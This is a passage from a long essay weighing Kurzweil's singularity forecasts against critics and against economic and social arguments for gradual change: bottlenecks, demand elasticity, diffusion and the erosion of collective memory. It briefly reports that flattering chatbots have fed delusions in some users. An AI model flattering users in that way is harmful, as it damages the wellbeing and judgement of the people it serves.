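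Kurzweil's illustrations sometimes suggest even faster growth than his law. In the 2005 chapter he wrote that the next twenty years' worth of progress would take fourteen years, and the twenty after that only seven. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, took him literally and argued that this sort of reasoning quickly becomes absurd. If each block of twenty years' worth of progress took half as long as the one before, infinitely many blocks would fit into 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. Bess's objection holds for the illustration but not for the law, under which the rate of progress doubles every decade. At that rate, successive blocks take about 12.6, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and their total has no upper limit.

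### Who would see the break

Kurzweil describes the singularity as "a rupture in the fabric of human history", yet in the same essay he writes that mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture". Both statements make sense if the break is the point at which people with ordinary brains can no longer follow the changes.

He illustrates this with a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster. A year would be like a millennium for them. They would make themselves faster still, and at a million times human speed they would do a century's work in an hour. These figures count only their speed, so whatever their greater intelligence and numbers contributed would be extra. Someone whose mind sped up with the technology would see no break. In this respect, the metaphor of the event horizon, which is smooth for those who cross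 it, suits Kurzweil's account better than Vinge's.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, endorsed that reading. He wrote that the metaphor refers to the event horizon, not a point of infinity, and agreed that the singularity "is not a discrete event". He thought that seeing past the horizon is difficult, but that people can still work out a good deal about what lies beyond it.

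Kurzweil is less clear about what happens to those who stay behind. In the 2005 chapter, he says that "unenhanced biological humanity" will experience the rupture. But in an essay he wrote at 53 and reprinted in the 2020 collection, he predicts that people who choose to remain biological "really won't notice it". Machines will look after them as "transcendent servants", using a tiny fraction of their thinking, and most of what the machines do will escape human attention. Perhaps people would feel the rupture as it began and later stop noticing it. Kurzweil does not explain the discrepancy, which matters because if enhanced people see no break and unenhanced people do not notice one, it is unclear who would experience it.

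Kurzweil expects most people to link their brains to computers. He imagines robots the size of blood cells travelling through the brain's capillaries and connecting its neurons to the machines, which would multiply its hundred trillion connections by a million. He differs most sharply from Vinge on whether the result would still be human. Vinge counted close links between people and computers among his routes to superhuman intelligence, but thought any of the routes would end the human era. Kurzweil says the resulting civilisation "will remain human", even though he expects its nonbiological part to be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence by 2100.

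Much of this disagreement is about the meaning of "human". Kurzweil defines humans as the species that seeks to reach beyond its limits, so any successor that grows out of human civilisation and keeps expanding counts as human almost automatically. Vinge could accept every detail of Kurzweil's forecast and still say that the human era was over. They also face a factual question about how much the original person would influence what an almost entirely machine mind wants. That influence might be small, and Kurzweil's curves cannot settle the question because they measure only the mind's power.

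### The dates

The 2001 essay derives its dates from an estimate of the brain's computing power. It assumes a hundred billion neurons, each with a thousand connections, and 200 calculations per second in each connection, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023, and as much as all human brains combined around 2049. Even a hundredfold error in the estimate would matter little to his argument, because on a curve this steep it would move the date by only a few years.

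Computing power alone does not produce intelligence, and Kurzweil expected the software to come largely from scanning the brain and copying its methods. He predicted that by 2029 computers would pass the Turing test, in which judges converse with a machine and cannot tell it from a person. He put the singularity in 2045, when the machine intelligence created in a single year would be about a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. Present-day AI was developed with little use of brain scans, so his prediction for 2029 may prove right even though part of his reasoning was wrong.

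He has kept to both dates, which appear again in his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*. In September 2026, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* reported that he stood by 2029 and expected people to multiply their intelligence by up to a million by 2045. Orf (2026), in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, a Croatian reprint of an article from *Popular Mechanics*, also put his singularity nineteen years away. The economist John Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, a repost of his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, joked that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is always twenty years away. The joke is unfair to Kurzweil, because 2045 was forty years away when Quiggin wrote the review.

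It fits his forecasts about ageing better. In the essay he wrote around 2001, at 53, he expected that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'* (Hopewell, 2026) reports that in June 2026 he thought ageing could become reversible within about a decade.

### The missing knee

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that progress was just reaching the "knee of the curve", where an exponential trend becomes noticeable before it turns explosive, and he marked the knee on his graph. The blog post *singularity is near* (2005) objects that "exponential curves do not have knees."

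If a quantity doubles every ten years, a graph of its first century seems to stay nearly flat and then shoot up, passing a tenth of its final height in year 67. On a graph of its first two centuries, the curve seems to bend much later, passing a tenth of its final height in year 167. In both cases the bend comes 33 years before the graph ends. Anyone who draws such a graph up to the present will conclude that growth has recently begun to take off, and people could have concluded the same in 1900.

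Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, similarly complained on his blog, The Technium, that an exponential always seems to rise to infinity "just about now". He also objected to Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity", a graph that plots the time between each great event in evolution and technology and the next against how long ago the event happened. Both scales are logarithmic, and the points form a nearly straight line heading towards the present. But the horizontal axis measures years before the present, so the line would point to the present whenever somebody drew it.

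Kurzweil conceded most of this in his reply to Kelly. He wrote that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" and that nobody should extend the line on the countdown graph, which was meant only to show that change has accelerated. He defended the idea of a knee in the curve by pointing to the effects of growth. The network that preceded the internet grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000 in three years, and only a few thousand scientists cared. The internet's later growth from 10 million to 80 million computers took the same time and followed a curve of the same shape, but this time the growth changed the world.

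That is a good answer, but it makes the knee depend on how the technology affects people rather than on the shape of the curve. The internet became important when the number of connected computers was no longer negligible compared with the number of people, and every technology has its own threshold. Dating the break therefore requires knowing those thresholds, which the growth curve does not contain. Kurzweil's own parable unintentionally illustrates this. Lily pads that keep doubling go from covering less than 1% of a lake to covering all of it in seven doublings. The story has a dramatic moment because the lake is finite, which also means that the doubling has to stop.

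### Milestones and S-curves

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit the curves he wanted. Kurzweil replied in *One Half an Argument* that the trends become clearer as he adds more points, and asked whether anyone really thought that some device from 1901 offered better value than those of 2001. This reply is convincing for computers, because their speed and price are easy to measure. It does not defend the countdown graph, whose points are events that somebody judged important.

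Kurzweil's 2005 chapter combines fifteen lists of key events, from compilers such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and relies on their agreement, since all show much the same acceleration. Combining the lists cancels the quirks of individual compilers but not any bias they share, and all of them wrote at the recent end of the timeline, which people know and care about most. The graph also gives equal weight to very unequal events, such as the fourteen years from the personal computer to the World Wide Web and the two billion years from the origin of life to complex cells. If the recent steps are smaller, much of the acceleration disappears.

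The physicist Theodore Modis condensed the lists into the 28 milestones that Kurzweil used, but he drew the opposite conclusion. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), he assumes that all the milestones are equally important, so complexity rises faster when they come closer together. He then fits both an exponential and a logistic curve, the standard S-curve, to the resulting values. The two curves give very different dates for future milestones, and on the S-curve milestones eventually become less frequent.

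Modis, in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that every exponential in nature eventually turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. He takes Kurzweil's knee as the moment when the two curves begin to separate, and concludes that only about tenfold growth can remain after it. The mathematics shows where such a figure can come from. If K is the final level and r the early growth rate, the S-curve and the exponential it resembles at first are

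x = K/(1 + e^(−rt)) and x = Ke^(rt)

The exponential is 1 + e^(rt) times as high as the S-curve. It is 10% higher when e^(rt) is 0.1, and the S-curve is then at K/11, with elevenfold growth still to come. If an observer could detect a gap of only 1%, the S-curve would be at K/101 when the gap became detectable, with about a hundredfold growth still to come. Modis's tenfold limit is therefore as arbitrary as the knee it starts from. Computing per dollar has also grown far more than tenfold since 2005.

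Modis's general point is stronger. Kurzweil already accepts that each method follows an S-curve, and he expects the whole process to reach the physical limits of matter and energy within a couple of centuries. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), he says he and Modis disagree only about how long the curves will take to level off. The paper adds that Modis's faith in S-curves deserves the same scrutiny as Kurzweil's faith in exponentials. An S-curve looks nearly identical to an exponential until it starts to bend, so we can't tell from the historical record which one is right. This is a bigger problem for Kurzweil because he predicts a specific year.

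### Whether everyday life has accelerated

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, denies that there is any acceleration to extrapolate. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aircraft, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% in those years. By contrast, Nordmann, born in 1956, could name mainly the information age and the contraceptive pill as changes in his own life. He also watched men walk on the moon, "with little to come of it".

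Nordmann attributes the steep rise in productivity since about 1750 to the spread of capitalism, which creates markets and divides labour and is distinct from technical progress. He thinks Moore's law held partly because the chip industry adopted it as a plan and spent heavily to meet it, so nobody should expect it to carry over to medicine or brain science. One of his examples is direct links between brains and computers, which carried 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 in 2006. Enthusiasts projected that they would match the speed of speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that this projection left out the enormous concentration needed to send each bit. The enthusiasts' date was too early, but by 2023 researchers had built surgical implants that turned attempted speech into text at about half the speed of conversation, so the obstacle was less permanent than he suggested.

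Kurzweil's general answer to such doubts is that new technologies now spread faster. The World Wide Web reached a quarter of the population of advanced countries within about a decade of its beginnings. But a technology can spread quickly without changing life as much as clean water or electric light did. Kurzweil and Nordmann are measuring different things, so both can be right. If the benefit of computing rises only with the logarithm of its power, as in Vinge's half-serious rule for software, then exponential progress in machines produces steady progress in daily life. Nordmann's evidence is one family's experience up to 2008, before machines could hold a conversation, so it cannot rule out a later acceleration. It does show that exponential progress in computers had not yet made daily life change at an accelerating rate.

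### Computing per dollar since 2001

Kurzweil's case is strongest in computing, and there the essay provides a formula precise enough to test. He fitted it to the machines of the twentieth century, with S for the calculations per second that $1,000 buys and y for the year:

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((y − 1900)/100) − 11)

It gives these values:

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
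|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | About 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 1.2 years |
| 2025 | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 8 months |

Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card launched in January 2025 at $1,999, allows a rough comparison. It performs about 105 trillion ordinary calculations per second or, by the most favourable count, about 3,350 trillion of the very low-precision kind that suits neural networks. After adjusting for inflation since 2000, the first figure is a five-hundredth of what the formula predicts for the same money, and the second is a sixteenth. Kurzweil could reply that even the larger gap puts the world only about eight years behind his curve.

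The pace is a bigger difficulty for him. The card's predecessor, the RTX 4090, came out in October 2022 at $1,599 and performed about 83 trillion ordinary calculations per second. Per dollar, the two cards are almost equal, but the formula predicts more than a fivefold improvement over the 27 months between them. Low-precision calculations per dollar did double, but mainly because the newer card works with four-bit numbers instead of eight-bit ones. Two products from one company are a small sample, and launch prices reflect demand as well as cost. Still, even the better result is a doubling time of more than two years, about what Kurzweil found for the 1950s, and his law now requires less than one year. The total computing power available for AI has grown enormously, largely because companies are spending much more on it. In his equations, that spending should have made computing per dollar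 improve faster than ever.

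## The case that economies and institutions will spread the change out

Several people who take very capable machines seriously think the rest of the world would take decades to change, even if computing returned to Kurzweil's curve or one of Vinge's routes produced a superhuman mind next year. They argue that however clever a machine is, it would still have to deal with laboratories, building sites, customers and regulators.

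### More's surge and Benford's friction

Max More and the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford both made this case in Hanson's 1998 discussion of Vinge. More had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that a human-like mind running at great speed would still have to do experiments and wait for the results, and would need slower minds to cooperate. He thought a few such minds would hardly change the world, while millions working together would bring swift improvement but no radical break. Even a true superintelligence would need plenty of money and would mostly have to work at the pace of the organisations around it.

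His evidence was that businesses had used office computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. But he allowed that physical change might not take long if mature robotics and nanotechnology arrived before the superintelligence did.

Benford, a physicist, wrote that a simple "resistive term", the part of an equation that represents friction, removes any singularity, and that real systems always contain friction. He had in mind breakdowns, power failures and the hostility of the people left behind.

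The mathematics only partly supports him. The hyperbola in the earlier tables, dx/dt = kx² with k at 0.02, reaches infinity in year 50. Now add friction in proportion to size:

dx/dt = kx² − cx

With c at 0.01, friction cancels half the initial growth, yet infinity only moves from year 50 to year 69. Friction that grows with the cube of size behaves differently:

dx/dt = kx² − cx³

Growth now stops at x = k/c, however small c is. With c at 0.0002, it stops at 100. So friction prevents the singularity only if it grows faster than the force it opposes. Power failures probably don't grow that fast, but political opposition might, since faster change gives more people a reason to resist it.

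### How a bottleneck works

A bottleneck is a slow step that limits the whole process however fast the other steps become. A project might need 80 days of thinking and 20 days of experiments and approvals. If machines do the thinking a thousand times faster, that part takes just under two hours. The whole project still takes a little over 20 days, so it is only about five times faster.

If p is the share of the time that the faster step used to take and s is how many times faster it becomes, then

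overall gain = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. In the example p is 0.8, and the overall gain depends on both steps as follows:

| Speed of thinking | Experiments and approvals unchanged | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 10 times | 3.6 | 5.6 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 5.0 | 9.9 | 48 |
| Infinite | 5 | 10 | 50 |

Once thinking is a thousand times faster, speeding it up further gains almost nothing, while doubling the speed of the slow steps nearly doubles the speed of the whole process.

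Hanson argued in the 1998 discussion that a single cut in the cost of thinking gives the economy a one-time jump in output but does not by itself make growth faster afterwards. The jump could still be large. A fivefold rise in output over twenty years is growth of more than 8% a year, about four times the usual American rate.

The example also gives only the duration of one project, not the number that can run at once. A society with abundant thinking and many more laboratories could run a great many. The example also holds the 20 days fixed. If good simulations replaced 15 of them, the project would take about five days, and the gain would be nearly twentyfold instead of fivefold.

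### Whether fast tasks can replace slow ones

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is how strongly buyers switch from one input to another when their relative price changes. Suppose thinking makes up 80% of the economy and physical work 20%, and let a and b be the amount of each compared with today. A standard formula gives output as

Y = (0.8a^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.2b^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

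If thinking becomes a thousand times more plentiful and physical work stays the same, output changes as follows:

| σ | How well thinking replaces physical work | Output compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Not at all, as with left and right shoes | 1 |
| 0.5 | Poorly | 5 |
| 0.9 | Fairly well | 154 |
| 1 | The borderline case | 251 |
| 2 | Well | 650 |
| Infinite | Perfectly | 800 |

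When σ is 0.5, the formula is the same as the one for the project. For any σ below 1, output has a ceiling that no amount of thinking can raise. That ceiling is five times today's output when σ is 0.5, but about two million times when σ is 0.9, which is too high to be much of a constraint. The bottleneck argument therefore requires σ to be well below 1.

The economist Charles Jones calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". His favourite example, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986 because a rubber seal failed. He also points out that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user is not nearly 100 million times more productive.

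Jones and Christopher Tonetti have tried to measure the effect in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), which divides American production into tasks that either people or machines can do. A firm automates a task when a machine costs the same as a person, so the switch itself brings no gain. The gain comes later, because machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, private business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to identify which tasks firms had automated, a step they call "heroic", so the exact figure deserves some caution.

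In the model's projections, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the broad pattern of the past. If AI instead makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060, which is a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. Economists built the model to show how bottlenecks restrain growth, but bottlenecks delay the explosion only while some of them remain.

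American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. In *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), the Chinese edition of his journal article, Jones suggests that growth could pass 5% if AI eventually removes nearly all the weak links. (According to an author's note in that edition, he went on leave to work for the AI company Anthropic on 30 June 2026, and the company first approached him after he had finished the article.) In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he adds that weak links may speed up the dangers even as they slow the benefits, because someone who uses AI to break a single link, such as the financial system, can do great harm at once.

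### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on people and institutions. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they predict that AI's large economic and social effects will be slow, "on the timescale of decades".

The case for gradual change rests partly on distinguishing three stages that people often confuse. In examples from Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to use it throughout their work is diffusion. Invention can progress spectacularly while diffusion has hardly begun. A law firm has to check the tool's mistakes, decide who is liable for them, retrain its staff and perhaps change how it bills clients. A better model does little to speed up most of that work.

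Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology*, based on the essay, sum up the future of work as "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same". He and Kapoor expect more and more human jobs to consist of controlling AI systems. As the critical post *AI is Not Normal Technology* notes, they also consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, incoherent. This limits the essay as a reply to Vinge, because part of its case assumes that no superhuman mind is coming, whereas More granted such a mind and argued that its effects would still be slow. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of diffusion does not depend on that assumption, but it leaves out new firms that machines run from the start. Such a firm has no staff to retrain, and it could take an old firm's clients without persuading the old firm of anything.

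In a later guide to their thesis, on the website AI as Normal Technology, the two stress that nobody can predict a technology's social effects from the technology alone. AI companions, and the delusions that flattering chatbots have fed in some users, surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many people thought imminent did not materialise. So "normal" does not mean predictable. They expect change to be slow enough to manage as it comes, even when nobody has foreseen it.

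### Quiggin's knife-edge

John Quiggin asked what people would spend their money on, whereas the arguments above all concern what machines can do and how fast organisations adopt them. His post on the blog Crooked Timber, *The singularity and the knife-edge* (John Q, 2005), took Moore's law as given and described two futures. In one, computers go on doing much the same things at almost no cost, and their contribution to growth fades. In the other, digital methods take over one industry after another, and each industry then improves at the pace of computing. Communications had already done so. Its productivity had grown by 4 or 5% a year for decades, until growth jumped to about 70% a year around 1990.

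Which future arrives depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose the price halves ten times, to about a thousandth of its old level:

- If the elasticity is 0.5, people buy 32 times as much computing and spend a thirty-second of what they did.
- If it is 1, they buy 1,024 times as much and spend the same.
- If it is 1.5, they buy nearly 33,000 times as much and spend 32 times what they did.

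Computing takes over the economy only if purchases grow by a larger factor than the price falls. Quiggin called this a knife-edge, because the familiar growth of around 3% a year continues only if the elasticity stays very close to 1. He thought it was slightly higher in 2005. He also suggested a reason why it might stay near 1: in problems such as weather forecasting, each equal improvement takes several times more computing than the last. (The economist William Nordhaus later built formal tests on similar reasoning.)

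For a product that takes up a small part of total spending, this elasticity nearly equals σ, so Quiggin and Jones are largely arguing about the same quantity. But that quantity does not stay fixed. Once computers can draft contracts, people want more computing at every price. Past demand for computers without that ability is therefore a weak guide to later demand.

Quiggin returned to the argument in October 2026, when he read a discussion of AI and growth by the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas and realised that he had sketched the relevant analysis 21 years earlier. On 29 November, he applied that analysis to the AI boom in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026). If superintelligent agents become real, he wrote, AI will grow until it takes over the economy. Otherwise, it will transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, but leave others largely unchanged, and most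 of the money now going into giant data centres will be lost. He found the second outcome "a bit more plausible", citing a chart on which spending on AI computation had flattened, but added that nobody could be sure.

The discussion that prompted him is a good statement of the gradual view, because it concedes so much. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening. They also accept that nothing in standard growth theory rules out an economy that doubles every year. But they argue that double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years requires five things at once:

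- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines make, instead of turning to things that machines cannot fully provide.
- Someone can afford to buy the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- Cyber incidents caused by AI do not destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research, so that technology itself improves explosively.

If each of the five had a 70% chance of holding and they were independent, all five would hold only 17% of the time. They are surely not independent, since machines good enough to do messy physical work would make several of them more likely at once, so the real chance is higher than 17%. Moll and Imas offer growth of 4 to 5% a year as a more reasonable baseline. At 4.7%, a country doubles its income in 15 years. After a century and a half of 2% growth, that would be a discontinuity in the forecaster's sense,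 and many people who call themselves gradualists are predicting one.

### The replies from those who expect explosive growth

In a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson took seriously the possibility of much faster growth, as did the economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu in a 2023 paper. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*, they define "explosive" growth as 30% a year for the world economy, which would double it every two to three years.

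Their central argument starts from labor, which economies cannot manufacture. A firm can use its profits to buy more machines, but a new worker takes about twenty years to raise and train. If machines could do everything workers do, including building more machines, firms could buy workers too. They could then double every input, which would double output, and better ideas would raise output further. The growth rate would rise as output grew, which is the condition for the hyperbola, unless the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas cancelled the effect.

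In the hundred-day project, this means machines take over the 20 slow days as well. Robots can run experiments day and night, simulations can replace some of them, and a rich economy can build more laboratories. Coey makes a similar complaint in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* about Jones and Tonetti's model, in which new ideas improve all tasks by a general rule. He argues that in practice inventors would have every incentive to aim at the bottlenecks. This seems right for laboratories and building sites, but it is less convincing for a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years or a planning committee that prefers to move slowly.

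Growth could also accelerate long before machines do everything. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes simulations in which growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of useful tasks, though growth above 30% takes more like 50 to 70%. A simple example shows how the first figure is possible. If machines take over 30% of tasks in two years and the people who did them move to the other 70%, each remaining task has 43% more workers. Output can then rise by 43%, or about 20% a year, even if doing more of one task can't make up for doing less of another. This assumes that displaced workers find new work at once and do it equally well, but the slow organisations More describes could delay that move.

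In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate published in Asterisk, Besiroglu pointed out that poorer countries catching up with richer ones have often grown by more than 10% a year. Their record shows that factories, roads and institutions can change at that pace when the knowledge is available, which is evidence against the view that construction and paperwork alone must hold growth to 2 or 3%. It doesn't show that invention can go so fast, because these countries were copying technology that already existed.

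### What the evidence of 2026 can decide

Forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade run from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). So far the aggregate figures look like the low end of that range. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's research institute, reports that AI use has grown rapidly while its effects on the labour market have remained fairly muted. At the end of November, Wolfers was "still waiting for AI's productivity boom" (*AI Won't Fix Our Debt*, 2026).

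This is what the gradual view predicts, but it is also what the early part of an explosion would look like. Korinek and colleagues worked out three scenarios for the American economy:

| Scenario | Output in 2030, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme | 32% higher, with growth reaching 15% a year |

Almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so it is hard to tell them apart from the figures for 2026. The extreme scenario also includes bottlenecks. The model sets σ at 0.5, and physical tasks hold research back so much that faster research adds less than 1% to labour productivity by 2030. Growth still reaches 15%, because AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then. Explosive growth is therefore possible despite bottlenecks if automation comes fast enough. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics,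 which would push growth higher, and financial crises and political resistance, which could push it lower.

Better evidence would come from the slow steps. If AI keeps improving while new drugs still take as long to reach patients and power stations as long to build, the bottlenecks are still limiting change. A sharp fall in those times would mean that the bottlenecks are easing. Wages would also be evidence. While people remain the weak links, their pay should rise, and in the extreme scenario wages outside cognitive jobs end up 34% higher than they would have been without AI. Falling pay for electricians and builders during a boom in output would suggest that machines had taken over the physical work as well. For Quiggin's question, the most useful measure would be the share of all spending that goes to computing as its price falls.

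Some of the predictions have dates. Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* points out that the default scenario of Epoch AI's model had the world economy growing by 23% in 2027. Nothing in the 2026 figures suggests that this is about to happen. Moll and Imas point to a bet that American output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. The threshold is generous to their side, which would win even with steady growth of 12%, a rate far above their baseline of 4 to 5% and fast enough to double American incomes in about six years.

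## The continuity objection, that change can outrun shared memory

The continuity objection holds that sufficiently fast change erodes a society's collective memory and shared context. Collective memory is what a society as a whole still knows, records and refers to from its past. Shared context is the background knowledge and expectations that people need in common to understand and cooperate with each other. The objection starts from the possibility that slow institutions, though an obstacle to anyone in a hurry, are also how a society keeps what it has learned.

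No single author has made this objection in full. Its parts come from a writer on long-term thinking, a computer designer, several historians and sociologists, and a philosopher who died in 1952. Most were not writing about the singularity, and some described modern life without objecting to it.

### A future too close to plan for

Stewart Brand helped to found the Long Now Foundation, which is building a clock meant to run for 10,000 years. In *The Singularity*, a chapter of his book about the clock, Brand (1999) argued that the prospect of a singularity changes how people behave, even if it never comes. People who expect the world to become unrecognisable treat the distant future as unknowable, not just unknown. They see little point in preparing for it, so they come to admire speed, and behaviour that once looked reckless comes to look like "swift and decisive action".

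The computer designer Danny Hillis, who had the idea for the clock, described the same loss from his own life in a passage that Broderick (2001) quoted in a mailing list post. When Hillis was a child, people talked about the year 2000 as the future, and three decades later they still did, as if the future had been "shrinking one year, per year" for his entire life.

Any fixed date comes closer at that rate, and Hillis himself partly blamed the three zeros in the year 2000. Once 2000 had passed, governments began setting climate targets for 2050 and scientists projected sea levels for 2100, so people did start looking further ahead. His complaint better fits believers in Kurzweil's singularity, whose date has stayed at 2045 as it gets closer.

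Brand also feared that society could be "dismembered". Some people would ride each new technology out of sight, while others would feel its pull without being able to see it, and only those near the leading edge would understand the world. He took the image from the way a black hole stretches a falling traveller. It fits better than he explained, because the hole stretches the body by pulling harder on the near end than on the far end. An equal pull on every part, however strong, would not stretch it. By this analogy, rapid change divides a society only when some people move with it faster than others.

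Those differences can grow even if nobody falls further behind in years. Suppose one group always trails the leaders by a decade. If technology doubles in power every ten years, the leaders' technology is always twice as powerful. If it doubles every two years, theirs is 32 times as powerful, and if it doubles every year, 1,024 times. The gap stays constant only if the delay shrinks as fast as the doubling time. Kurzweil observed that new technologies spread more quickly than old ones, so the delay may be shrinking. But Brand was worried about understanding, and people can own a device long before they understand what it has changed.

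Brand ended the chapter by assuming that humanity would "somehow dodge it or finesse it", helped by early warnings and correctives. Broderick compared him to a man who sees a tsunami coming and intends to sit it out, and concluded, "I don't think he gets it." Broderick was right that disliking an event does nothing to prevent it, but people build technology, unlike tsunamis, so an early warning has more chance of changing the outcome.

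### What the slow layers keep

Elsewhere in the same book, Brand divided a civilisation into six layers, from the fastest-changing to the slowest: fashion, commerce, infrastructure, governance, culture and nature. He called them pace layers and summed up how they work together as "Fast learns, slow remembers." The slow layers preserve the results of experiments in the fast ones and limit what is tried next. For example, a company can try a new kind of contract in a month. Courts may take years to decide which of its terms are fair, but other companies can then rely on the answer.

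Trouble comes when one layer forces its pace on another. Brand's example was commerce pushing nature to move at commercial speed, which destroys forests and fisheries. A singularity would likewise force its pace on law and culture. If contracts changed every hour, any court ruling on them would be obsolete by the time it was issued.

The slow layers might instead hold the fast ones back, as gradualists predict. Pace layers therefore support the case for gradual change at least as well as they support the fear that change will outrun shared memory. The order of the layers is also not always reliable, because culture can change faster than infrastructure. American support for same-sex marriage rose from about a quarter of adults in 1996 to about 70% in 2021, while many of the world's railways still use a track width that engineers chose in the first half of the nineteenth century.

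### Experience and expectation

George Santayana wrote in *The Life of Reason* (1905) that "progress, far from consisting in change, depends on retentiveness", just before his line that those who cannot remember the past are condemned to repeat it. He argued that people who retain nothing from experience remain infants for ever, and that when change is absolute, "there remains no being to improve", nor any direction in which to improve it.

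In *Futures Past* (1979), the historian Reinhart Koselleck distinguished the "space of experience", the past that people can still draw on, from the "horizon of expectation", what they think is coming. A European peasant before the industrial age could expect to live roughly as his grandparents had. From the late eighteenth century, people increasingly expected things that nobody had experienced, and they called the difference progress. Vinge's strong claim is the extreme case, in which experience is no guide at all to the future. Koselleck did not make that connection, and he was describing modernity rather than warning against it.

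The philosopher Hermann Lübbe called a related effect the shrinking of the present. As innovations multiply, people need to look back fewer years to find a world that seems foreign, and they can count on familiar conditions for fewer years ahead. If 3% of what people need to know goes out of date each year, half of it is obsolete after 23 years, but at 30% a year this takes less than two years. Yet Lübbe also saw that fast-changing societies set up museums and protect old buildings as no earlier society did, which he understood as compensation for the loss of the familiar. Faster change may therefore lead people to make more deliberate efforts to remember the past while making what they remember less useful.

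Hartmut Rosa, a sociologist, built on both men in *Social Acceleration* (2005 in German). He distinguished faster technology, faster social change and a faster pace of life, and he compared the speed of social change with the length of a generation. In early modern Europe, major changes in work and family took several generations. By the industrial period they took about one, and now several happen within a single lifetime. This matters for memory because parents can teach their children a trade only if the trade lasts long enough for the children to practise it.

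Historians disagree about how people now see the future. In *History in Times of Unprecedented Change*, Zoltán Boldizsár Simon responds to the French historian François Hartog, who holds that since the Cold War the present has come to dominate both past and future. Simon thinks Hartog looked only at politics. He argues that in technology and ecology people expect enormous changes, among them nuclear war, climate catastrophe and the singularity. These differ from older hopes of progress because nobody imagines them growing out of what came before, and people who imagine such a future also cut themselves off from their past. Simon treats this as a new way of thinking about history, and he considers it irrelevant whether the imagined events ever occur. His work is good evidence of how people picture the future, but it doesn't show that anyone is forgetting the past.

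Anthony Judge came closer to that claim in *Forms of Presentation and the Future of Comprehension* (1980), which responded to a report that saw no limits to learning, written for the Club of Rome, a think tank. Judge objected that a society learns something only when people absorb it, not when somebody records it, and that each new document competes with the others for people's limited attention. Even dramatic events become "nine-day wonders", and documents end up in systems that do not connect. He concluded that collective memory seemed open to "very rapid erosion". He based this on a comparison between societies and individuals with failing memories, which he offered to start a discussion and did not support with measurements.

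These writers supply material for three separate arguments: that the loss of continuity harms people, that it slows progress, and that it leaves nobody for whom the change is progress.

### Continuity as something people need

The harm argument has four premises:

- People need shared context in order to trust, understand and cooperate with each other.
- Shared context takes time to form.
- Beyond some speed of change, it goes out of date faster than people can rebuild it.
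- The benefits of the change do not make up for the loss.

David Manheim, who writes about cooperation and the risks of technology, gives the most precise support for the first three. He starts from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on other people's choices. People can cope with chance if they know the odds and the rules. Rapid change can take away the rules, until the players cannot tell whether they are still in the same game. He compares shared expectations to a map, which helps travellers only if the landscape stays fairly stable.

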